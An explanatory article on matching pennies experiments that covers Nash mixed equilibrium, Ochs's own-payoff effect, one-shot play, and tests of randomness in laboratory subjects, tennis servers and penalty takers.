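# Mixed-strategy play in matching pennies experiments and the case for stochastic choice models

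## What does Nash equilibrium predict in matching pennies?

Matching pennies is a game for two players. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, then both show their coins at once. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and matching pennies is its simplest example of a game in which a predictable player loses. In experiments with many versions of the game, paid volunteers depart from the standard prediction in regular ways. These departures have led some economists to model people as choosing the better option more often than the worse one, but not every time.

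Some situations outside the laboratory have the same structure. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, give the example of a penalty kick, where the goalkeeper wants to dive the way the ball goes and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way. They also describe a manager who hopes to be audited only when prepared, and an auditor who would rather catch sloppy record keepers.

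### The game and its equilibrium

Experimenters usually replace heads and tails with neutral labels and vary one payoff. The row player chooses Up or Down, the column player chooses Left or Right, and each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left (probability q) | Right (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (probability p) | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down (probability 1 − p) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

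The row player gains from a match (Up with Left, or Down with Right), and the column player gains from a mismatch. When X = 1, the two players' positions mirror each other. When X is larger, the game is called asymmetric matching pennies.

No pair of fixed actions is stable, because one player always gains by switching. At Up/Left, the column player gets nothing and would do better with Right. At Up/Right, the row player gets nothing and would switch to Down. The column player would then switch to Left, and the row player would switch back to Up.

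In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's available actions. The payoff to a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs from the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the row player chooses Up with probability p and the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player expects qX from Up and 1 − q from Down. The column player expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right.

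A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player is expected to do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. A player's expected payoff is a straight-line function of that player's own probability of choosing an action, as *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004) notes for all games of this size. For the row player it is p(qX) + (1 − p)(1 − q). The row player's only best response is Up for certain if the line slopes up, and Down for certain if it slopes down. If the line is flat, every value of p is equally good. So a player mixes in equilibrium only when both actions have the same expected payoff.

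Suppose, then, that q is above the value at which Up and Down pay the same. The row player chooses Up for certain, the column player answers with Right for certain, and q is zero, which contradicts the supposition. Starting with q below that value produces the same kind of contradiction, by way of Down and Left. The row player must therefore be indifferent:

qX = 1 − q, so q = 1/(X + 1).

If the column player is willing to mix, the column player must be indifferent too:

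1 − p = p, so p = 1/2.

These two conditions give the only equilibrium. For the three values of X that matter most in what follows, it works out like this:

| X | p (Up) | q (Left) | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the row player's prize for Up/Left, X, rises from 1 to 9, Nash equilibrium predicts that the row player still chooses Up half the time, while the column player, whose payoffs have not changed, cuts Left from half the time to a tenth. Most people find this strange. It happens because X appears only in the row player's indifference condition, which determines q, the probability that the column player chooses Left. If the column player still chose Left half the time, Up would be worth 4.5 to the row player and Down only 0.5, so the row player would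 always choose Up and the column player would switch to Right. The row player mixes only if Left is rare enough to make Up and Down worth the same. At X = 9, the players reach Up/Left in one round out of twenty, and the row player's expected payoff rises only from 0.5 to 0.9.

The logic has uncomfortable consequences for policy. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) describe a game between a soldier on night guard, who may sleep, and an officer, who may inspect. A harsher punishment doesn't change how often the soldier sleeps in equilibrium (half the time, with their numbers), but it makes the officer inspect less. Raising the officer's reward for catching a sleeper from 1 to 9, however, lowers the soldier's probability of sleeping to 10 per cent.

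### What an experiment can check

Four predictions follow, and a laboratory can test each of them.

- The frequencies themselves. Over many rounds Up should appear half the time and Left a fraction 1/(X + 1) of the time.
- No own-payoff effect. A change in X should not move the row player's frequency of Up. Intuition goes the other way, and so did the volunteers in the experiment that the economist Jack Ochs reported: Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, found that they chose Up more often when it could pay more.
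- No effect of scale. If an experimenter multiplies all of one player's payoffs by the same positive constant, the constant appears on both sides of that player's indifference condition and cancels. Playing for dollars instead of dimes should change nothing. (Raising X alone is different, because it changes one payoff relative to the others.)
- Independence over time. A player who draws each choice afresh from the same probabilities produces a sequence in which earlier rounds carry no information about the next one.

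Of these predictions, *no own-payoff effect* provides the most robust test because it requires so few assumptions. The value q = 1/(X + 1) assumes that the row player cares only about average payoffs, so that a prize of 9 is worth exactly nine times a prize of 1. If the row player dislikes risk, a prize of 9 is worth less than that, and the equilibrium q is higher. The equilibrium p stays at one half either way, because it depends only on the column player, whose attitude to risk cannot matter when the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1.

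### What it means to play a mixed strategy

Whether the theory implies independence over time depends on what the probabilities p and q describe, and game theorists have never agreed on that.

The most obvious reading of a mixed strategy is that the player randomises on purpose, as poker players sometimes do when they bluff. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the naive interpretation and doubt that equilibrium captures why people randomise. A tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and is far from indifferent between rates, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent. At X = 9 and q = 0.1, the row player earns an average of 0.9 from Up, Down or any mixture of the two, and so has no reason of their own to choose p = 1/2. Osborne adds that, in the theory, players do not choose their probabilities to keep the opponent indifferent. The equilibrium conditions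 only describe a state that no player has a reason to leave.

*Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) tests how people play when they have no incentive to follow the equilibrium mixture. Subjects played 200 rounds, and from round 24 a computer secretly took over as the opponent and drew its actions from the equilibrium mixture. In one of the two games, an asymmetric matching pennies game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, both players should choose Left two thirds of the time. Over the last hundred rounds, the researchers could reject that frequency for 6 of the 15 row players and 14 of the 15 column players. The result shows that an opponent's equilibrium play does little to make people play the equilibrium themselves, though it does not show that the subjects made a mistake, since departing from the mixture did not lower their average earnings.

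A mixed equilibrium can also describe a population in which no individual randomizes. Suppose each game pairs one person at random from a large group of row players with one from a large group of column players. If half of the row players always choose Up and the other half always choose Down, each column player faces Up with probability one half, just as if every row player were tossing a coin. Osborne treats the two descriptions as equivalent, while Battigalli (2026), in *Mixed Equilibrium*, prefers the population version, in which mixed actions are statistical distributions across people. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, make a slightly different distinction. They say an equilibrium may be a rational recommendation for a game played once, or the point where learning or evolution settles when two populations interact repeatedly.

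Others interpret the probabilities as beliefs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' conjecture about what that player will do. They show that in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. Under this interpretation, hardly any behaviour could contradict the theory. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it predicts only that each player picks some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies both actions are best responses, so even a row player who chose Up a hundred times in a row would not refute it.

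Another interpretation of mixed strategies is that players act on small private influences that the payoff table leaves out, such as a passing mood, so their choices look random to everyone else. Osborne and Rubinstein find this fragile, because a manager whose decisions depend on his breakfast will change them when the price of eggs changes. In John Harsanyi's 1973 version, each player's payoffs contain a small unobserved disturbance, which makes it closely related to the noisy-choice models that later experiments made prominent.

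### Random matching and fixed pairs

How experimenters match subjects largely determines which interpretation of the equilibrium they are testing. Under random matching, each subject keeps one role and faces a newly drawn opponent every round, which is a small-scale version of the population interpretation. The natural measure is the frequency of Up across all row players. A group split evenly between people who always choose Up and people who always choose Down would satisfy the theory, even though none of them randomises.

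With fixed pairs, the same two people play each other throughout. If the row player always chooses Up, the column player will soon always choose Right, and an opponent can exploit any other pattern too. Equilibrium therefore predicts that each individual's choices are independent over time, which tests the reading of equilibrium as deliberate randomisation. Choices alone don't test the belief reading in either arrangement, so an experimenter would have to ask the players what they expect.

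Shachat and colleagues describe fixed pairs as the typical design in the literature. They observe that when such a pair misses the equilibrium, nobody can tell whether the players' adjustment to each other failed to settle there or the equilibrium never influenced their play, which is why they used a computer opponent. In the asymmetric game, fixed pairs can also cooperate to earn more than they would in equilibrium, which strangers who meet for a single round can hardly do. If X = 9, the row player always chooses Up and the column player chooses Left one round in three, the row player averages 3 and the column player about 0.67, against 0.9 and 0.5 in equilibrium.

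How players are matched seems to affect the results. In *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, Friedman and Zhao (2021) compared random pairing with paying each player their average payoff against the whole opposing group. Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour relatively well under the second method.

### Why constant-sum games looked like the fairest test

A game is constant-sum if the two payoffs add up to the same total in every cell. The game in the table above is constant-sum only when X = 1. Many experimenters preferred constant-sum games because they rule out several rival explanations of behaviour at once.

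The main appeal of the equilibrium strategy is that it is also the maximin strategy, the one whose worst case is best. With X = 1, a row player who chooses Up half the time expects 0.5 whatever the column player does, so the strategy protects against being outguessed. Shachat and colleagues say this is why constant-sum games give the theory its best chance. The lecture slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* add that the equilibrium is unique, that concern for the other player's earnings has no role, and that risk aversion is irrelevant when only two outcomes are possible. Concern for the other player doesn't matter because that player always gets 1 minus one's own payoff, so caring somewhat about them only rescales one's own payoffs, which doesn't affect the equilibrium.

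With a higher X, the row player's Nash strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff. At X = 9, the row player's maximin strategy is p = 0.1, which guarantees 0.9. The Nash strategy, p = 0.5, also earns 0.9 if the column player plays q = 0.1, but only 0.5 if the column player always chooses Right. Shachat and colleagues call a game unprofitable when the Nash and maximin strategies differ but the equilibrium payoff equals the maximin payoff. They cite Robert Aumann's objection that the Nash strategy then carries a needless risk.

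Ken Binmore, Joe Swierzbinski and Chris Proulx argued in 2001 that equilibrium predicts reasonably well in constant-sum games where each player has two actions. Selten and Chmura reply that a good fit is hard to judge without a competing prediction. This is especially hard when X = 1, because subjects who ignored the payoffs and pressed buttons at random would also produce the equilibrium result, p = q = 0.5. The predictions differ when X = 9, where (p, q) is (0.5, 0.1) under Nash equilibrium, (0.1, 0.5) under maximin and (0.5, 0.5) under random button-pressing.

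## What did Ochs's 1995 experiment find?

Several well-known tests of mixed equilibrium before 1995 used constant-sum games, and few of them changed the payoffs. Sarin and Vahid (1999) describe some of these tests in *Predicting How People Play Games*. In 1965 Malcolm and Lieberman had nine pairs of volunteers play one game 200 times, and in 1987 O'Neill had 25 pairs play a different game 105 times. Rapoport and Boebel did change the payoffs in 1992, but the second version of their game added 5 to every payoff of both players, which does not change the equilibrium.

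Ochs compared three games that differed only in X, the row player's prize for Up/Left, which was set at 1, 9 and 4. Row players chose Up about half the time when X was 1 and more often when X was larger. Nash equilibrium rules out this own-payoff effect because the column player's payoffs were the same in all three games.

### How the experiment worked

Goeree and colleagues report that sixteen subjects took part in each game, eight in the row role and eight in the column role. Subjects kept their roles throughout, and the experimenter paired them at random every round. With eight possible opponents and about sixty rounds, a subject met each opponent seven or eight times on average. The groups were much smaller than the large populations game theorists imagine, but subjects had little reason to study any one opponent.

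According to Sarin and Vahid, players announced each round what share of the next ten plays should go to the first action, rather than choosing play by play. The first action was Up for row players and Left for column players. Players received payoff information once per round, after all ten plays. After 640 plays, a subject had therefore made only 64 decisions and seen results 64 times.

The design pushed players to think in probabilities and let the experimenter observe mixing. In an ordinary experiment, a choice of Up doesn't show whether the subject randomised, but a subject who announces six Ups in ten is plainly mixing. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, group the experiment with three others that asked for mixtures directly. Across the four, some subjects almost always put everything on one action, some almost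 always mixed, and others switched between the two in long runs. Equal weights were popular even where the equilibrium called for something else. But the method may affect the answers. Subjects may mix because the experimenter has given them a way to do it, or they may ignore that option and randomise privately.

Sources differ on how long the games ran. Goeree and colleagues give a range of 56 to 64 rounds, while Sarin and Vahid report 56 rounds at X = 9 and 64 at each of the other two values. But when Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used the data in 1995 to test a model of noisy choice, their table for the X = 4 game stopped at round 52. Turocy (2016) reproduces their figures in *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial on fitting such models. Goeree and colleagues' count of 1,560 observations across the three games also suggests 52 rounds per game, with ten plays a round. The games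 probably ran for 56 and 64 rounds, and later analysts used only the first 52.

A discrepancy in Turocy's tutorial helps to confirm that players made ten plays per round. Turocy refitted McKelvey and Palfrey's model to the first sixteen rounds and got the same estimates but a different log-likelihood, a measure of fit whose size grows in proportion to the number of plays counted. Turocy's figure was −2,796 and theirs was −1,747. Turocy had assumed 2,048 plays in each role, but eight players making ten plays in each of sixteen rounds produce only 1,280. Rescaling Turocy's figure to 1,280 plays gives −1,748.

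Subjects earned points that served as lottery tickets for a cash prize, a method intended to make their attitudes to risk irrelevant. To a risk-averse person who ranks gambles by expected utility, a 4 per cent chance of a prize is worth exactly four times as much as a 1 per cent chance, whereas $4 is worth less than four times as much as $1. Other experimenters have doubted that the method works, but if it does, the prediction q = 1/(X + 1) holds even for row players who dislike risk.

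Goeree and colleagues say that the prizes were meant to give row and column players the same expected earnings. The conversion rates that McKelvey and Palfrey used, and that Turocy copies, instead equalise the most that each player could earn from a single play. For the X = 4 game, they value a point at 0.28 cents for a row player and 1.11 cents for a column player, in 1982 money, so either could earn at most 1.11 cents per play. In equilibrium, a row player would earn 0.22 cents per play and a column player 0.56. Whichever account is right, each play was worth about a cent at most, and a mistake cost a fraction of that.

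### What the players chose

At X = 1 both groups divided their plays about equally, which fits both Nash equilibrium and random play, so the X = 4 game is more informative. McKelvey and Palfrey's table, as Turocy gives it, divides that game into blocks of sixteen rounds and a final block of four. The last two columns below follow from q, because Up earns an average of 4q points and Down earns 1 − q.

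| Rounds | p (Up) | q (Left) | Average points from Up | Average points from Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 0.61 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Over all 52 rounds, p averages 0.56 and q averages 0.35. The column players chose Left much less often than those in the X = 1 game, even though their payoffs were the same. Nash equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of this surprising shift, but it was only about half as large as predicted, from 0.5 to 0.35 instead of to 0.2.

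The row players' departure is smaller but harder to reconcile with the theory, because the predicted change was zero. Goeree and colleagues plot the averages for the three games and describe a positive correlation between X and the frequency of Up, which they credit Ochs with noticing.

At the frequencies in the table, row players averaged about 1.07 points per play, compared with 0.8 in equilibrium, and column players averaged about 0.52, compared with 0.5. Up paid more than Down in every block, and more than twice as much in the first 32 rounds, so a row player who put all ten plays on Up every time would have averaged about 1.39. Row players as a group moved towards Up but stopped well short of choosing it every time.

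Column players had a much weaker reason to change. Turocy calculates that in the first sixteen rounds, Right was worth 0.59 cents per play and Left 0.53, a difference of about half a cent over a round of ten plays. Always choosing Right would have earned them about 0.56 points per play over the 52 rounds, compared with the 0.52 they got.

The frequency of Up rose from 0.527 to 0.610 over the first 48 rounds, so the row players moved away from the equilibrium as they gained experience. The frequency of Left rose a little, then fell towards its equilibrium value without reaching it. This fall makes sense because Right becomes more attractive as Up becomes more common.

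In the last block, however, row players cut their frequency of Up to 0.455 while it still paid about 60 per cent more than Down, and most column plays went to Right although Left had become slightly better. This is weak evidence that play was settling at the equilibrium, even though p was back near 0.5 and q was at its lowest, because the block contains only four decisions from each player. If the game ran to round 64, these were also not its final rounds.

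The frequencies in the table drift and do not complete a cycle. A cycle would follow the order in which players abandon fixed actions in this game, with Up becoming common, then Right, then Down, then Left. In the table p rises and q then falls, as in the first half of a cycle. But p falls too early, while Up still pays more, and the two frequencies never return to where they started. Any faster cycle would not show up in averages over sixteen rounds.

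### Why chance and careless choice do not explain it

The usual calculation appears to rule out sampling error. In rounds 33 to 48, the eight row players made 1,280 plays. If each play had been an independent toss of a fair coin, the standard error of p would be 0.014, and the observed 0.610 would be almost eight standard errors above one half.

That calculation overstates the evidence, because the plays were not independent. Each decision produced ten of them. The strictest way to treat this grouping within a round is to count each decision as a single toss, which leaves 128 tosses and a standard error of 0.044. The average of 0.610 is then about two and a half standard errors above one half. People also have habits that last for many rounds. Suppose seven of the row players split their plays evenly and the eighth always chose Up. The group's p would be 0.5625, and the actual average over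 52 rounds was 0.561. One such player could therefore, in principle, have produced the whole effect at X = 4.

The effect recurs with other people, which rules out chance. Up became more common with a larger X across the three games, and in a later replication of the X = 9 payoffs by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber, the frequency of Up averaged above 0.6 in all six sessions. If the cause were just a run of stubborn row players, they should favour Down about as often as Up. Goeree and colleagues call own-payoff effects the most common departure from Nash equilibrium in matching pennies games whose equilibrium isn't an even split.

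If some subjects carelessly ignore the payoffs and play at random while the rest play Nash equilibrium, that can account for the column players' departure from equilibrium but not the row players'. Random players choose Up half the time on average, and so do Nash players, so any mixture of the two groups does too. At X = 4, a population that is half Nash players and half random ones would choose Left with probability 0.35, the average of 0.2 and 0.5, which is just what the column players did. It would choose Up with probability 0.5, but the row players chose Up 0.56 of the time overall and 0.61 of the time in the third block.

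Risk aversion has the same limitation, since it can raise the equilibrium q but cannot change the equilibrium p. Maximin play fits the data even less well. At X = 4, a row player who wanted the best guaranteed payoff would choose Up only a fifth of the time, but the subjects shifted toward Up.

The explanation has to make p itself depend on X. According to Goeree and colleagues, Ochs suggested that the effect came from errors in decision-making. This differs from the half-random population above in how the other players respond to errors. If column players choose Left more often than they should, Up pays more, and row players who notice this, even imperfectly, will choose Up more often.

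### The same game played once

Repeated play lets people learn, but it also lets their errors reinforce one another. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt removed both effects by having people play each game only once. The paper pairs games in which Nash equilibrium predicts behavior well, including matching pennies, with versions of the same games in which different payoffs make it fail.

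The subjects were economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who took part in groups of ten and earned an average of $35 for a two-hour session. Each session began with ten rounds of a different two-person game against changing partners, so all subjects had some laboratory experience before the one-shot games. The experimenters separated the two games in each pair by placing different games between them. Fifty people played the symmetric version of matching pennies, 25 in each role.

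The row player chose Top or Bottom. In the symmetric version, the winner of each play got 80 cents and the loser got 40. The experimenters then changed only the row player's payoff for Top/Left, to $3.20 in one version and 44 cents in another. Subtracting 40 cents from each payoff and dividing by 40, which doesn't change the equilibrium, turns these into the game that opened this subject, with X equal to 1, 7 and 0.1.

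| Row's payoff for Top/Left | X | Nash p (Top) | Observed p | Nash q (Left) | Observed q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 320 cents | 7 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 44 cents | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

In the symmetric game, the 25 row players split 13 to 12. With the larger prize, 96 per cent of them (24 of 25) chose Top, and with the smaller prize, 92 per cent chose Bottom. If each of the 25 had tossed a fair coin, the probability of 24 or more choosing Top would have been less than one in a million. Each player made only one choice in the game, so the result can't be due to one person repeating the same choice.

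The column players' choices were close to Nash equilibrium. They chose Left 16 per cent of the time in one game, where the equilibrium prediction is 12.5, and 80 per cent in another, where it is 91. But in the theory, column players mix because they are indifferent between Left and Right, and these players were not. Against row players who almost all chose Top, Right was worth 78 cents on average and Left 42. Most column players evidently guessed what the row players would choose and took advantage of it.

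Choosing Top for the large prize was only narrowly the right decision for the row players. Top was worth about 85 cents on average and Bottom 74, because four of the 25 column players had chosen Left. If only three had, Bottom would have been the better choice. The 24 people who chose Top were probably attracted by the $3.20 rather than judging the odds that finely, and enough column players failed to anticipate this for Top to earn more. Goeree and Holt attribute the pattern to lopsided payoffs combined with unreliable guesses about what other people will do. They suspect that the Nash prediction succeeds in the symmetric game by coincidence, because errors in either direction cost the same there.

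The own-payoff effect was much smaller in Ochs's experiment, where p reached 0.61 at X = 4, than in Goeree and Holt's one-shot game, where p was 0.96 at X = 7. Experience probably accounts for part of the gap, since row players who keep choosing Up soon meet column players who keep choosing Right. The methods also differ, because a subject with one play must commit to one action, while a subject with ten can favour Up and still choose Down four times. Goeree and Holt's subjects, students at Virginia, also played directly for dollars rather than for lottery tickets. Goeree and Holt nevertheless cite Ochs as evidence that the effect persists when people play the game many times.

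## Do players choose independently from round to round?

In Ochs's X = 1 game, both groups divided their plays about evenly, as Nash equilibrium predicts. But an average near one half is weak evidence that anyone randomised. A player who alternates Up, Down, Up, Down plays Up half the time, and an opponent who notices the pattern can then win every round.

Real players can be predictable from round to round and still have the right average. When Shachat and colleagues secretly replaced the opponent with a computer, one row player chose Left in 61 of the last hundred rounds, close enough to the equilibrium frequency of two thirds to pass a statistical test. But the player's score on a test of independence implies only two switches between actions in those hundred rounds. Someone drawing each choice independently at the same rate would have switched about 48 times.

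### How to test a single player

The simplest test compares one player's frequencies with the equilibrium. If a player chooses Left with probability two thirds, the number of Left choices in a hundred rounds will fall between 58 and 76 about 95 per cent of the time, and researchers reject the theory for a player outside that range. About one player in twenty will fall outside it by chance, so the results count against the theory only if many more do.

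Another test uses the indifference condition, under which a player's two actions should do equally well over many rounds. This mainly tests the opponent's behaviour, since the two actions do equally well only if the opponent mixes in the right proportions. The test is useful in sport, where researchers don't know the payoffs but can count the points won with each action.

Neither test takes account of the order of the choices. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) does so by counting runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. The sequence Left, Left, Right, Left contains three runs. If a player chooses Left fifty times and Right fifty times, independent choice produces 51 runs on average, and between about 41 and 61 in 95 per cent of cases. A player with more runs than that switches too often, and one with fewer runs switches too rarely. Researchers can also use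 a regression to estimate how the chance of an action depends on what both players did in earlier rounds.

### O'Neill's card game

Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment long looked like the best evidence for equilibrium play. Each of his 25 pairs played 105 rounds together. In each round, each player showed an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. The row player won if both showed Jokers or if they showed two different number cards, and the column player won otherwise. The winner got a nickel. In equilibrium, each player shows the Joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2.

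Treating the three number cards as a single action makes this game a form of matching pennies in which the row player wants the Jokers to coincide. According to Walker and Wooders, the only equilibrium of the whole 105-round sequence is for both players to draw independently in every round, whatever their attitudes to risk.

The group averages were close to the prediction. The lecture slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* report that row players chose the Joker 36.2 per cent of the time and column players 42.6 per cent, and the frequency of each number card was within about three percentage points of 20 per cent.

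Individual players strayed much further. Walker and Wooders list each player's frequency of the Joker, which ranges from 16 to 72 per cent. The column player at 72 per cent faced a row player who showed the Joker in only a third of the rounds and won 42 per cent of all rounds. That row player would have won 72 per cent by always showing the Joker, if the opponent had not reacted.

In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) re-examined O'Neill's data and found less support than he had reported for minimax play, which in a constant-sum game is the same as equilibrium play. The players' choices were strongly serially correlated, and play did not move closer to equilibrium as the players gained experience.

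Their regression predicted whether a player would show the Joker from both players' choices in the previous two rounds and from combinations of those choices. The slides report the share of players for whom each influence was statistically significant:

| Influence on the next choice | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Own past choices | 48% |
| Opponent's past choices | 30% |
| Past outcomes (both players' choices combined) | 38% |
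| Any of the influences tested | 62% |
| Opponent's choice in the same round | 8% |

Brown and Rosenthal conclude that the players who responded to their opponents' past moves did not believe those opponents were playing the equilibrium. Someone who thinks the opponent draws independently has no reason to look at past moves.

The last row of the table is more favourable to the theory. A player cannot see the opponent's current card, so a link between that card and the player's own choice would mean that the player had predicted it. Such a link appeared for 8 per cent of players, hardly more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Although players' choices followed patterns, their opponents rarely managed to use them.

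### Why people fail to produce random sequences

One explanation is that people are bad at imitating chance. In experiments by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, subjects either played matching pennies for 150 rounds, wrote down all 150 of their plays in advance, or tried to imitate 150 tosses of a fair coin. The researchers rejected independence for 40 per cent of subjects in the ordinary game, 65 per cent when subjects wrote their plays in advance and 80 per cent when they imitated a coin. Playing against a live opponent seems to make people's choices more independent, perhaps because they try harder or because the opponent's moves interrupt their habits.

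Players typically switch too often. In the slides' estimates, the chance of choosing heads is 0.42 after one head, 0.32 after two and 0.21 after three, compared with 0.5 each time for a fair coin. People would behave like this if they remembered only their last few choices and tried to balance heads and tails among them.

In *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, Shachat (2002) had subjects play O'Neill's game by stating the mixture they wanted and letting a machine randomise for them. Their choices still did not match the equilibrium, so at least part of the failure lies in what people intend to play rather than in difficulty randomising.

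Information about past play also affects players' choices. In *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1994) had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Varying what players could learn about their opponents' past choices and payoffs had a significant effect on play. The information would have made no difference if people who understood the game had drawn every choice from fixed probabilities. Shachat and colleagues list the study among those in which repeated play typically failed to converge to Nash equilibrium.

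### Does a mixed equilibrium hold itself in place?

Players lost nothing on average by leaving the equilibrium against the equilibrium-playing computer that Shachat and colleagues used. Half of their 60 subjects played the constant-sum game with the two-thirds equilibrium, and the other half played a game in which each player could take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble on getting 2 or nothing. The equilibrium of the second game is an even split between the two options, but the maximin strategy is always to take the safe payoff.

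Across the two games, the researchers rejected the equilibrium frequency for 41 of the 60 subjects. They rejected independence for 26, and in more than twenty of these cases the player had too few runs, staying with one action for long stretches rather than making the usual mistake of switching too often.

The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a player follows one of a few strategies in each round and sometimes switches to another. They could observe only the choices, so they used the model to infer the strategies. In the constant-sum game, the possible strategies were to always play Left, always play Right, mix the two evenly, or play the equilibrium mixture. Row players stayed with a single strategy for between about five and eleven rounds on average.

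If players kept changing strategies at the estimated rates, row players in the constant-sum game would eventually spend 32 per cent of their time on the equilibrium mixture, and column players only 10 per cent. The even split would be the most common strategy in both roles, at 41 per cent for row players and 54 per cent for column players. In the game with the safe payoff, where the even split is the equilibrium, row players would spend 90 per cent of their time on it and column players 53 per cent. So people stay at a mixed equilibrium mostly when it is 50:50, which they are inclined to play anyway.

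A computer that plays a fixed strategy cannot exploit players' mistakes, and the theory's defenders can reply that players stick to equilibrium play only when their mistakes can be exploited. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested this with poker players recruited at the World Series of Poker. In each game, 21 of them faced a computer that played the equilibrium mixture for 15 rounds and then increasingly tried to predict their next move from their last few. The researchers warned the players that the computer would exploit any departure from correct play.

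The poker players departed from equilibrium play anyway, and their choices depended on past rounds, if anything, more than when they played people. But this cost them little. Players swapped roles halfway, so equilibrium play would have won them half the rounds. They won 49.6 per cent in the constant-sum game that Shachat and colleagues had used and 48.5 per cent in O'Neill's. At a dollar a win over 150 rounds, they lost about 60 cents in the first game and $2.25 in the second.

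Players also took little advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Thirteen other poker players faced a computer that gave every action the same probability. In O'Neill's game they won 57.5 per cent of the rounds, while the best reply would have won 62.5 per cent. In the other game they won 50.9 per cent, barely more than they would have won against a computer playing the equilibrium.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

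Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis because its players, unlike laboratory subjects who play an unfamiliar game for an hour, spend years learning to be unpredictable for large rewards. The server aims left or right, and the receiver guesses which. They treat each point as a constant-sum game whose payoffs are the two players' chances of winning the point. Those chances depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, so each match contains four separate games. Their data come from videotapes of ten matches, mostly major finals, and cover 40 such games and about 3,000 first serves.

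They ran the same tests on O'Neill's data. The table shows how many cases failed each test at the 5 per cent level, with the number expected by chance alone in brackets.

| | Tennis servers (40 cases) | O'Neill's subjects (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal win rates | 1 (2) | 10 (2.5) |
| Choices not independent | 5 (2) | 15 (2.5) |
| of these, too many runs | 3 | 13 |

Servers won 64 per cent of points when they aimed left and 65 per cent when they aimed right, close to the equal rates that equilibrium predicts. But a test that pools all 40 cases firmly rejects independence between serves (p = 0.001), mainly because servers switched direction too often, though less so than O'Neill's subjects.

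The equal win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a test on about 75 serves per case can miss a real difference. Walker and Wooders calculated how often their test would detect one, using a hypothetical but realistic example in which the receiver should guess left two thirds of the time. If all the receivers guessed left only half the time, servers would win 68.5 per cent of points on one side and 61 per cent on the other, and the pooled test would detect this difference 58 per cent of the time.

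Later studies used many more serves. Levitt and colleagues report that in 2007 Hsu, Huang and Tang found equal win rates and no serial dependence in a broader set of matches. In *Nash at Wimbledon*, Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders analysed about half a million serves. They devised a new test because the earlier one suits data with few matches and many points in each.

Men's win rates fitted the theory well, but women's fitted less well. The new test gives a range of p-values instead of a single one, and for women's first serves 44.9 per cent of that range lay below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejection. Even so, the women came far closer to equilibrium than O'Neill's subjects.

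The most recent evidence is less favorable to the theory. *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026) describes two studies that used the Match Charting Project, a large public record of professional matches. In one, Leonidas Spiliopoulos found that some top men's serves were more serially dependent than others'. In the other, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong rejected the prediction that every serve direction gives the same chance of winning the service game. They argued that servers would do better with a strategy computed by dynamic programming, a method that finds the best plan by working backwards from the end. The apparent success of equilibrium in tennis therefore depends partly on the data and test used.

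The cleanest evidence for the theory comes from football penalties. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) found that players' chances of success were statistically identical across the directions they chose and that their choices were serially independent. However, penalties are a poor test for serial dependence. According to the slides, they are few and different players often take them, so a kicker has little chance to settle into a rhythm, as someone making 150 choices in an hour might.

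### Do professionals bring the skill into the laboratory?

In Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), *Experientia Docet*, professional footballers and college students played two card games for money. One had payoffs based on the success rates of real penalties, and the other was O'Neill's. The professionals played close to equilibrium and independently over time, while the students did not. In O'Neill's game the professionals' average frequencies were 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent, compared with the predicted 40, 20, 20 and 20. If the finding is right, the theory's many failed predictions in earlier experiments may be due more to the use of students as subjects than to flaws in the theory.

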